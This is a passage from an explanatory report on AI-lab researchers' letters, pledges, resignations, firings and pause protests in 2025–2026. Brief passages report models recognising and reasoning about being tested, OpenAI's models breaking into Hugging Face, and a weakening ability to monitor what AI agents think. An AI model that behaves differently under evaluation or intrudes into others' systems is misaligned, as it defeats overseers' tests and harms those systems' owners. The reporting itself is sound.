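By July 2026, the *Pacing the Frontier* letter had 1,224 signatures from company employees, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. This is not a good test of Nanda's figure of 50, which referred to people who would say that everyone should stop. The letter asked for much less than a ban, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it within about a day. A better test would be a letter calling for a ban that the companies disliked.

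Nanda did not expect companies to fire anyone for signing such a letter, since that would create a martyr. He feared that senior managers would start to see safety researchers as troublemakers and stop listening to them, and thought this had already happened to some degree after several waves of departures at OpenAI. Outsiders would rarely see this loss of trust, but researchers could ask each other whether colleagues who spoke out still took part in important decisions a year later.

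Soares's hope that company leaders would eventually speak up has come partly true. Anthropic endorsed the option of a pause in June 2026 and said a real one would need companies in several countries to stop together under rules everyone could check, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*. But Anthropic did not ask to be shut down. Scientific American noted that sceptics can read such announcements as business strategy. Sceptics would find it harder to say that of an employee whose statement embarrassed the company.

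How policymakers react is the most important question and the least studied. One commenter pointed out that Washington's attitude changed after ChatGPT, when officials could see for themselves what AI could do, which suggests that demonstrations persuade people better than brave statements do. The commenter said the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement had probably had some effect too, but did not know how much. Everyone in the exchange offered only their own impressions. Interviews with legislators and their staff could help to separate the two influences.

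On present evidence, Nanda has a good case for staying quiet, because he doubts that a ban would work and believes his job reduces the danger. His case does not apply to a colleague who thinks a ban is clearly better and has little influence to lose. Soares wrote that he was very sceptical that the trade-off favoured silence for everyone, even if it did for Nanda.

### The statement that people agreed with but would not sign

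Bagiński and Buteau also circulated a short statement, mainly among alignment researchers outside the companies. It roughly matched the view of Lucius Bushnaq, who had commented on their first essay that he supported "some form of global ban or pause" and feared that the present course would probably end with a superintelligence killing everyone. Some researchers agreed with the statement but refused to sign it, so the pair wrote a second post responding to their reasons.

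They wanted a sentence that a legislator or an ordinary voter could understand and repeat, with a list of names to show that experts believed it. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in 2023 had already done this for the claim that AI could cause extinction. But they had heard that some politicians, once told about the danger, ask whether the experts want to stop or only want more money for their own projects, and they thought "there are catastrophic risks" was too weak an answer.

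| Reason for refusing | The authors' reply |
| --- | --- |
| "I already speak publicly." | A joint list of names reaches people who will never read one researcher's views. |
| "I would word it differently." | So would everyone, and each change means asking every earlier signer again. |
| "It leaves out my main concern." | Adding each person's concern would lose other signers. |
| "I am not really an expert." | The list can give each person's actual role and let readers judge. |
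| "I don't want to stand out." | Sign on the condition that enough colleagues do. |
| "It does not describe my view accurately." | This is a good reason not to sign. |

Some researchers objected that they were competent to judge a technical danger but not to recommend a law. One reply was that policymakers want clear signals from experts before they make difficult decisions, and that an expert can say an agreement would be better than a race without claiming to know when a pause should begin. This answers part of the objection, but knowing about neural networks does little to help a researcher judge whether a ban would drive development underground or give governments too much power. A voter who saw the list of names might not distinguish technical expertise from policy expertise.

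Other people would not support a permanent ban, or wanted the text to say how the ban would end. The authors replied that no law is permanent in that sense. They had in mind something about as hard to reverse as the bans on human cloning or ozone-depleting chemicals. If scientists and the public later agreed that superintelligence was safe, they expected that someone would successfully argue for lifting the ban. They conceded that this might take too long, as some people think it has with nuclear power and new medicines. FLI's 2025 Statement addressed the same worry by setting two conditions for lifting the ban.

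The authors answered the objection that governments would find superintelligence too valuable to give up by listing other tempting technologies, including human cloning and nuclear and biological weapons. They asked readers to imagine a million clones of the mathematician John von Neumann, all raised to serve the United States, and pointed out that no country had tried it. Nuclear weapons are a poor example, since several countries built them. Cloning is a better example but still only loosely comparable, because a government would have to wait decades for its clones to grow up, whereas AI companies already earn large revenues from each step towards superintelligence.

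The disagreement over timing was more serious. A researcher who had signed FLI's pause letter in 2023 and now considered it premature told Bagiński and Buteau that repeated calls for a pause could sound like crying wolf. This person argued that in a few years there would be stronger evidence of misaligned AI, and that a pause would be more useful then because AI systems might be able to do alignment research during it. Others wanted to save the field's limited political capital until after a catastrophe. Bagiński and Buteau replied that a disaster only leads to good policy if people already understand what it means, and that experts who wait for one before explaining it may find that somebody else has explained it first. Their reply is a good argument for describing the danger early, but a weaker one for proposing a particular remedy early.

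The post argued for the statement without quoting it, which one reader complained about, and gave people's reasons for refusing to sign but not the number of signatures. This reader thought the authors should have started by asking the people they most wanted which sentences they would sign, instead of writing a text and then asking researchers to accept it. Another reader said scientific societies write their position statements this way, redrafting until nobody has a major objection. Another commenter, who had been quietly circulating FLI's Statement, believed its organizers had secured some of the famous signatories before the commenter received it.

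### How conditional commitments work

Tegmark offered to let company employees promise to sign FLI's Statement if enough colleagues did. In this kind of conditional commitment, someone trustworthy collects the promises in confidence and publishes the names only once everyone's condition is met. Bagiński and Buteau suggested the same arrangement to anyone who did not want to stand out.

Suppose ten researchers at one company are considering a call for a ban. The numbers are invented.

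| Researchers | What each requires before signing |
| --- | --- |
| Ana, Ben, Chloe | At least 3 others sign |
| Dev, Elif, Femi | At least 5 others sign |
| Grace, Hugo | At least 8 others sign |
| Ines, Jun | Will not sign, because they oppose a ban |

If the organizers publish an ordinary open letter, nobody signs. Even the three boldest researchers each need three others to sign, and each has only two equally bold colleagues. An outsider who saw no signatures might conclude that nobody at the company wanted a ban, although eight of the ten researchers do.

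If all eight instead send the organizer promises to sign if enough others do, the organizer can look for the largest group whose conditions are all met. Grace and Hugo would not sign even if everyone else did, because seven others are too few for them. The first six researchers can sign together, because five others are enough for each of them. The organizer publishes six names, and the public still underestimates support by two.

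One person's change of mind can greatly change the result. If Femi becomes more nervous and will sign only with six others, the group of six can no longer sign together. Ana, Ben and Chloe need a fourth signer and cannot get one, so the organizer publishes nothing. If instead Ines comes to favour a ban and agrees to sign alongside eight others, nine people can sign, because Grace and Hugo now have the eight other signers they wanted.

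So a failed list is weak evidence of how many people agreed, though a published one does show that its signers were willing to be named. The method also helps only with fear of going first. It would not have swayed Nanda, who doubted that the policy would work, or people who objected to the wording, but it might have swayed the Anthropic employee who would probably have quit if enough people elsewhere felt the same.

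### The walkout proposal of May 2026

In May 2026, the post *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* applied this idea to stopping work. It proposed that researchers sign a pledge to stop advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees of each frontier company also signed, and it left both numbers open. The inspiration was synthetic biologists' recent decision to stop working towards mirror life because they could not rule out a catastrophe. Mirror life would be organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary cells.

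Walking away could mean a holiday, a sabbatical, unpaid leave or an unauthorized strike. It could also mean turning up for work but refusing to do anything except safety research. The companies would be OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

The organizers would first survey employees on whether any version of the pledge appealed to them. If one did, they would build a secure website where people signed with their real names and proved where they worked. The site would show how many people had signed at each company, without identifying the companies, and would reveal the signers' names only if the pledge took effect. The counts would let signers see a walkout approaching and prepare for it.

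The author expected the pledge to have some benefit even if nobody walked out. Surveys already show that AI researchers are worried. In one from 2023, 73% expressed substantial or extreme concern about biological weapons made with AI's help. A promise to risk one's job would be better evidence of how strongly people hold such views. The author thought a failed pledge would also help the case for regulation by showing that governments cannot rely on researchers to restrain the industry. Failure could support that conclusion without revealing how many researchers wanted to stop, since a few people with slightly higher thresholds can make a pledge fail.

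One practical obstacle is that the organizers would have to reach employees and check where they worked without alerting their employers, and the author knew of no risk-free way to verify a work email address. The survey would probably need approval from a research ethics board, so a university or similar institution would have to take part. Signers would also need a way to withdraw, especially if they changed jobs.

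Those who walked out could lose their income and perhaps their careers. About two thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States were educated abroad, by one estimate the author cites. Some have since become citizens or permanent residents, but a person on an H-1B work visa who lost their job would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might face closer government attention and consequences beyond dismissal.

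Requiring signatures from every company makes these problems worse, because the company with the fewest signers can block the walkout. If N is 50, and six companies have 500 signers each while the seventh has 49, nobody walks out, although more than 3,000 people have promised to. Leaving out the Chinese companies would make the condition easier to meet, but the author wondered whether Western researchers would still take part if their Chinese rivals kept working.

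Another objection, from a commenter, was that progress might depend more on chips and data than on researchers. The commenter also estimated that the companies they trusted least were only two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long pause would need people from xAI to join. The author replied that companies still needed their researchers and that a walkout would slow them down, but agreed that researchers might be running out of time to have much effect. MIRI's treaty team had estimated that perhaps a few hundred people at the leading companies are critical to those companies' work. If that is right, a fairly small walkout could matter, provided it included those people, but they also have the most pay and influence to lose.

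The author was not able to organize the pledge and offered it to anyone who wanted to take it up.

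## Employees who resigned and warned the public

The walkout pledge would have let researchers stop work together, but several have resigned from AI companies individually and publicly warned about what their employer was building. Politicians and reporters listen to these former employees because they know the companies from the inside, though their requests have been quite different from one another.

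### Daniel Kokotajlo

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI and left in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. At the time OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. After journalists reported the practice, OpenAI dropped it and said former staff would keep their equity.

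Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. On the day Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Kokotajlo wrote that the companies "can't even align or control their AIs today" and that later systems would be harder to understand. CBS News quotes him as calling the situation "insane" and saying it "must not be allowed to continue", which could mean he supports a halt, a pause or a ban on superintelligence alone. FLI's 2025 Statement, which he signed, is more specific and calls for a conditional prohibition.

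Kokotajlo also argues that it would be dangerous for the companies to solve alignment. He expects that their superintelligences would then obey "a tiny handful of people", which would concentrate power more than anything in history. More alignment research would not remove this danger and could make it worse, since an AI that reliably obeys is more useful to somebody trying to seize power. A ban that ended as soon as scientists knew how to control superintelligence would therefore not address this danger. FLI's other condition for ending a ban, strong public support, at least gives people outside the companies a say.

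His group estimates that superintelligence could arrive in one to ten years. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told CBS that AI would need years, if not decades, just to match the full range of human skills. Someone who agrees with West can support the same ban but consider it much less urgent.

### Jacob Coxon

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, resigned on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He worked on making models more capable and had not worked on safety. He had moved to Anthropic because he thought it was the more responsible company.

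Coxon announced his departure in a thread on X, much of which appears in International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He called this "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (Slack is a workplace chat program). As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on the people doing it, though he did not claim it was fake.

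In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He expected that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners in its oversight. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped colleagues justify pushing ahead. He had no misconduct to report, though Axios called him a whistleblower in its headline.

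His other reason for quitting was that models were becoming harder to monitor. He told Axios that models now recognize when somebody is testing them and reason about it, and that this had become "a daily fact" of the work. If a model can recognize a test, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

Coxon told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction and that the worst they could do was hack into something and damage infrastructure. He fears future systems capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human help. Decades of research might then take months, and people would not understand the results. He told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

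He first meant only to leave, but later decided that announcing his resignation could be useful. He asked researchers at the companies whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions, but he did not tell them to resign.

Coxon was more tentative about policy than the headlines suggested. He wrote that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in had made him more hopeful about deals between American companies. But he still expected a global race, and Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?* quotes him saying that stopping that race might take "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Such a ban would be a pause that stopped much the same work as a halt while it lasted, but Coxon said only that it might be needed.

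By November he had become more definite. On the 19th, after speaking to protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters, he told the news agency AFP that the company "should refuse to do RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and accused it of planning to start as early as 2027. According to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), he would have preferred to do safety research but thought there was not enough time. He now considered AI "a political problem" and said only political action would slow the companies down. Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), a French version of the interview, adds that he thought OpenAI and Anthropic had no choice but to coordinate and slow down.

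Coxon agreed with MIRI that research would come too late and that politics offered more hope, but did not join its call to halt frontier AI. A company that refused recursive self-improvement could still have people build stronger models. Someone would also have to decide how much of the work an AI may do before it counts as recursive self-improvement, because engineers already use AI to help write the code for new models.

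### Evan Hubinger's reply

Within a day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" solve the problem. In another post, quoted in Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, he said the risk from current models was low. Like Coxon, he worried about recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

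Coxon wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", or around 2030. Hubinger's 10% estimate covers the period to 2036, so readers can't tell from it how likely he thinks extinction is by 2030. The estimate is his personal judgement, and he gave no calculation for it.

Other researchers backed Coxon. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Joe Benton, also a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Alex Turner, who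 used to work at Google DeepMind, wrote that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone, and that it had been his job to think about how to stop it.

Neither company published a detailed rebuttal. Anthropic had recently committed to putting safety ahead of speed where they conflict, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Coxon complained that competition would make this promise hard to keep.

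Hubinger stayed at Anthropic. Stanciuc thinks Coxon and Hubinger disagreed about one argument, that stopping hands the lead to somebody less careful. On her reading, Hubinger still found this a good enough reason to keep working, and Coxon no longer did.

Another possible explanation is that they had different jobs. Coxon's work made models more capable, so by leaving he stopped contributing to what he feared. If Hubinger left, Anthropic would lose an experienced person from the work he considers furthest behind. Two people could agree about the danger and the race and still make opposite choices, for the reasons Neel Nanda gave for keeping his influence inside a company. However, alignment research at Anthropic might also speed up the race by making its models more useful and easier to sell.

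### Bilal Chughtai

Bilal Chughtai worked on AGI safety and alignment as a research engineer at Google DeepMind. He left in July 2026 and made his warning public on 14 September, six days after Coxon's. Coxon's resignation came after he had left, but it may have prompted him to speak.

He wrote that AI "has the potential to kill us all" and that people might be running out of time to prevent it. But he thought humanity could get through safely if companies coordinated to avoid a "manic race". The Cyprus Mail quotes his request to "pace AI development to a speed that society can handle", so that people could deal with new risks before they caused extreme harm. This is a call for pacing, close to what Amodei had proposed two days earlier. Google did not answer the newspaper's request for comment, which arrived outside business hours.

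Chughtai's case shows that a person's tone is a poor guide to the policy they want. His warning was as frightening as Coxon's, and he had worked on the problem directly, yet he asked for less than the temporary ban Coxon had suggested.

### What other departing staff wanted

Resignations over safety go back at least to 2023, and the people who left have taken a range of positions.

| Who | Left | Work there | Warning or request |
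| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, May 2023 | Neural networks | Wanted to speak freely about the risk; backed a conditional prohibition in 2025 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Governance | Had lost confidence in OpenAI; backed a conditional prohibition in 2025 |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Alignment | Said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, October 2024 | Readiness for AGI | Said neither the companies nor the world was ready |
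| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Safeguards research | Said the world was in peril from several connected crises |
| Bilal Chughtai | Google DeepMind, July 2026 | Alignment | Pacing |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Pretraining | Coordination, and perhaps a temporary ban on more capable models |

Brundage left on friendly terms. He wanted to be less biased, thought his research would have more effect outside the company, and felt he had done what he came to do. He planned to work on AI policy at a nonprofit. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company fully supported his decision, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns*. Someone who thinks nobody is ready for AGI can try to prepare people for it rather than stop it.

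Sharma's letter pointed less clearly to a policy. Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* quotes him as writing that the danger came "not just from AI, or bioweapons", and that employees constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most". A reader could share his unease about Anthropic and still favour any of the five positions on frontier AI, from voluntary commitments to a halt.

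Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI with Anthropic's other founders partly over safety, is the clearest example of a departing employee who rejects a halt. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, resigned in May 2024 amid disputes over how much priority safety should have, and then founded Safe Superintelligence to build superintelligence safely. John Schulman, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, left for Anthropic that August.

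Resignations may not slow the field, because an engineer who moves to another developer takes their skills along, and a group that leaves together can form a new competitor.

### The three researchers OpenAI fired

In October 2026 three more safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, went public after OpenAI fired them. Their work had included making models follow human intentions. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

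Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of losing control of AI and had examined the break-in from outside. He said a manager told him he was being fired over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes him as saying that talking to METR "was my job". He believed OpenAI had really fired him for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

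OpenAI gave a different account, saying an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. In the statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company did not specify what the three had shared or with whom, saying it generally keeps individual employment matters private. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI punished dissent or a real leak.

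In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three asked the company to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor models, and let its staff talk openly with safety researchers elsewhere. They did not use their dismissal to call for a halt. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and was finalizing contracts with outside assessors.

The firings may still discourage other employees from speaking out. Wang wrote that the message to remaining employees was that they "could be next". Colleagues who believe her version have a reason to keep quiet, even if OpenAI's version is true.

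### What a resignation can and cannot show

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation. That makes his warning hard to explain as marketing meant to impress investors with how dangerous the product could be, which is how people often dismiss warnings from AI companies. Anthropic was worth more than a trillion dollars when it went public in November, and Boursorama reported that most of his former colleagues had just become multimillionaires.

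He still had a financial interest in the industry because he held shares in OpenAI. At Stanford University on 9 November he called them "blood money" but was reluctant to part with them, explaining, "I like money, bro". After people mocked him online, he promised to donate everything he made from the shares to AI safety organizations, but didn't name any. The shares are not a convincing explanation for his thread, because although criticism of Anthropic might help its rival OpenAI, the thread was at least as hard on OpenAI.

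Giving up money is good evidence that a person means what they say, but no evidence that they are right. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months from runaway self-improvement. That engineer presumably had inside knowledge too. Coxon knows a great deal about pretraining, but a forecast of extinction also depends on whether alignment research succeeds, how governments react and how much a very capable system could do in the physical world.

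Departing staff are better witnesses to what their colleagues believe, and others can check these claims. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than to the press. Marks's remark about senior employees and Hubinger's reply both support this claim, though three or four people who chose to post on X are not a representative sample of Anthropic's staff.

The public record has a serious gap because some people left safety roles without announcing it. In 2025 Joaquin Quiñonero Candela stopped leading OpenAI's Preparedness team, which dealt with catastrophic risks, and became an intern on an OpenAI healthcare team. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported the move weeks later, based on his LinkedIn page. His predecessor, Aleksander Mądry, had also changed jobs without a public announcement. Either man might have been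 worried, bored or interested in something else, so outsiders cannot count them on either side.

Suppose five of a company's 1,000 researchers resign and warn the public. The public would read the same five statements whether 50 or 600 of the remaining researchers shared their fears. Employees who think the danger is small have no reason to resign over it, and those who leave for better pay don't usually announce that they felt safe. Resignation letters will therefore mostly express alarm, even at a company where most people are calm. They can also understate concern, because some worried employees stay silent for fear of losing money, friends or their jobs.

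An anonymous survey of all current and former staff would be a much better guide to their views. Nolan cites a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control. Those answers suggest that Coxon's colleagues are not unusual in taking the possibility seriously. They do not show how many people inside the leading companies want anyone to stop, because the questions were about danger, not policy.

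The size of a warning's audience also doesn't show whether the warning is true. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's in 2024 and about one million for Sharma's in its first 48 hours. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes much of the difference to timing, since public opinion had turned against data centres earlier in 2026. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true.

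Within about two days, however, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Nate Soares had argued that officials were waiting for a sign from researchers inside the companies, and their reaction to Coxon and Hubinger is some evidence for this. It is hard to know how much, because the officials also knew that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face only two months earlier.

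## Researchers who turned to protest and campaigning

Very few former employees of AI companies have gone on to protest, although Jacob Coxon's resignation reached a huge audience. The best-known organizers have other backgrounds. Michaël Trazzi worked in AI safety research, David Krueger is an AI professor, and Holly Elmore studied wild animal welfare.

### The hunger strikes of September 2025

On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* lists his three demands: that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI, that it use its resources to help end the global race through international negotiations, and that Dario Amodei explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives.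 Reichstadter had also fasted for 14 days in 2022 to press the mayor of Miami-Dade to declare a climate emergency.

A few days later Trazzi began his own fast outside Google DeepMind's office in London, where Denys Sheremet joined him. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, Trazzi had earlier interviewed Elmore about her first demonstrations.

Trazzi asked for less than Reichstadter, who wanted Anthropic to stop immediately, whatever its rivals did. Trazzi wanted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to say publicly that the company would halt frontier development if all the other major AI companies agreed to do so too. Hassabis could have made that promise without delaying any models, because DeepMind would not have had to halt until all the others had agreed.

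Trazzi gave up in less than two weeks, after he fainted and two doctors told him to stop. Reichstadter went on for 30 days, according to Futurism.

Readers of the online forums where many safety researchers discuss strategy disagreed about whether any of this was wise. One supporter first thought a more reckless company would be a better target, but later preferred Anthropic because many of its employees care about safety, and a hunger striker at the entrance might start arguments among them. This person believed worried staff had already influenced Anthropic's position on SB 1047, the California safety bill. Amodei had also spoken publicly about the dangers of AI, so he would look inconsistent if his company treated the striker badly.

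A critic thought the strike was closer to "delusional self-harm" than to legitimate protest. The critic saw no chance that it would force Anthropic to do anything, and expected it to attract attention only from people who already agreed. The critic also worried that the publicity might encourage others to starve themselves, and reported the post to the forum's moderators. Another reader, who had reviewed research on large nonviolent protests, was about 90% confident that such protests work and thought the forum dismissed them too easily. But this reader was very uncertain whether the evidence applied to hunger strikes.

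The critic was right about imitation, since Trazzi cited Reichstadter when he began his strike. But the critic had not expected the strikes to reach the mainstream press, and they did. Anthropic had not responded publicly after two weeks, and outsiders can't easily tell whether its staff argued about Reichstadter.

Trazzi's supporters can cite an answer Hassabis gave four months later, in January 2026. When a Bloomberg journalist asked him about a collective pause, he said "I think so", according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). Stop The AI Race (2026), the group Trazzi founded, credited public pressure for this answer in its invitation to a later march. The group also reported that Hassabis had called international coordination a key obstacle. The timing is weak evidence that the hunger strike changed his mind, because he was answering a journalist's direct question. Amodei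 expressed a similar willingness at Davos that month, although the striker outside his office had asked for something else.

### The march of March 2026

On 21 March 2026, nearly 200 people marched through San Francisco from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to Elon Musk's company xAI. Their one demand, which Financial Express quotes from the group's website, was that the chief executive of every major AI lab "publicly commit to pausing frontier model development" on condition that all the other major labs in the world, including those in China, "credibly" do the same. Independent auditors would check that every lab had stopped. The demand includes no date or condition for resuming work.

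Trazzi (2026) pointed out in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* that the march came shortly after Anthropic dropped a pause commitment from its safety policy. He also distinguished between a chief executive saying what he expects to do and committing to do it.

Even a full set of commitments would not start a pause. If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all made the promise but the Chinese company DeepSeek refused, none of the four would have to stop. If DeepSeek promised too, each of the five could keep training while it waited for the others to stop, without breaking its promise. Someone would have to propose a date and send in the auditors. The commitments would be useful mainly because they would make the companies' willingness common knowledge, so a chief executive could no longer cite rivals' ambitions as a reason to refuse talks.

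The demand was specific enough to attract people who would have avoided a general protest against AI. In *Stop AI march*, an account of joining a later march, the writer Sloan praises the demand as an actual objective that the companies could conceivably meet.

Nate Soares of MIRI, Krueger, Elmore and the Berkeley professor Will Fithian all spoke at the protest in March, which Trazzi called the biggest AI safety protest in US history. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* described a crowd small enough to fit into a couple of subway cars, mostly men and nearly all of them white. In *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, Krueger noted that far more people were relaxing in the sun in the park where the march ended than had marched. Passers-by had honked and cheered, and he wondered how to get them to join in.

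Some people in the field did not want to protest. One forum commenter complained that a protest reduces an argument to what fits on a poster, and that almost anyone with a background in AI safety would do more good by reading and writing papers. A full-time PauseAI volunteer thought the commenter had the wrong audience in mind, since the protests were aimed at the public, journalists and the politicians who hear from them. The complaint about time applies more to organizing a march than to attending one, which takes an afternoon.

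### How the demand changed

Stop the AI Race held at least three more marches or rallies in San Francisco that year.

| Date in 2026 | Where | Reported turnout | Main demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 March | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Nearly 200 | Each chief executive promises to pause if every other major lab does |
| 11 July | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Over 200, or about 400 | The same |
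| 17 September | OpenAI, Anthropic, City Hall | About two dozen, or "dozens" | San Francisco declares an emergency and enforces a pause |
| 14 November | OpenAI | About 150 | The United States and China agree to ban superintelligence |

Thirteen groups joined the July march, and Trazzi quoted Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the participants came from AI safety circles and half from groups such as opponents of data centres. Financial Express put the crowd at about 400, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* put it at over 200. Marchers were worried about rents, job cuts and environmental harm as well as extinction. Aleesa Carbo, a research fellow in a programme that trains AI safety researchers, said demonstrations alone might not change much but could move people to contact their representatives.

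The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that he opposes building a popular movement of this kind. He fears it would take up everyone's complaints and drop the issue of extinction, and that building it badly would waste the field's reputation for expertise. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replied that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and listen to whichever groups turn up. Leicht's worry is reasonable, but in July the coalition kept Trazzi's demand even though half the crowd may have come for other reasons.

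Trazzi himself changed the demand in September. Amodei and Sam Altman had just asked for government help in slowing down, and the federal government had not answered, so he asked San Francisco to enforce a pause. According to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026), the protesters also wanted a global treaty and urged employees of both companies to quit. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted only about two dozen people. A pause enforced by the city would stop OpenAI's and Anthropic's work there while their rivals elsewhere carried on, which the condition in the original demand was designed to prevent.

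By November the group had returned to the problem of rivals. Before a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents, it called for a treaty against superintelligence and announced events in about 20 cities, according to enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*, a Greek report that draws on AFP.

### David Krueger

Krueger told Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that he had thought AI was centuries away until he heard about deep learning in 2012. He entered the field partly to find out why experts were not afraid of extinction, and found that they had barely considered it and had no good counterarguments. He later became a professor at Cambridge. In *David Krueger*, a Future of Life Institute profile from that time, he was already calling AI a global coordination problem in which technical work was unlikely to be decisive.

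He initiated the 2023 statement on extinction that the Center for AI Safety published, and was disappointed by how little governments did in response. He then helped set up the UK's AI Safety Institute, but left in early 2024 after six months. He left partly because he could not continue his public outreach while he worked there, and partly because the institute concentrated on technical research and safety tests, which he considered too immature to rely on and likely to give false assurance.

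In late 2025 David Krueger announced a campaigning nonprofit called Evitable, meaning "not inevitable". He still holds a research chair and teaches at the University of Montreal, according to CIFAR's *David Krueger*.

Krueger thinks the danger comes at least as much from competition as from faulty engineering. A company that lets AI make its decisions will outperform one that waits for people to decide, so people who want to stay in charge will lose money and influence. AI could eventually run most of the economy without seizing it. Solving alignment would not necessarily prevent this, because companies might deliberately build systems that pursue profit at everyone's expense.

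He proposes getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, while leaving people their ordinary computers. He expects an open version of any powerful model to appear within about a year, so governments that allowed such models and policed their use would then have to watch every computer. In *AI is not inevitable*, the post that announced Evitable, he wrote that the barriers to his plan are "political, not technical".

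That seems too simple. The plan would spare inspectors much of the work required by MIRI's draft treaty, since there would be no legal AI data centres to monitor, but they would still have to search for hidden chips and secret factories. Better algorithms also pose a technical problem, because they could eventually make ordinary computers powerful enough.

Mattila, who is sceptical of both doomsday forecasts and government power, objected that people who want the state to have such authority must first show how software could kill everyone. Krueger admitted that nobody knows the exact path. He described robots that mine, manufacture and design more robots without human involvement, and said extinction was "more likely than not" on the present course.

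Evitable said on a fundraising page that its campaign could turn AI into a partisan issue or damage the reputation of the wider safety community. It planned to reduce those risks by testing its messages and seeking political balance. It also hoped to make the November 2026 US midterm elections serve as a referendum on frontier AI.

### Holly Elmore

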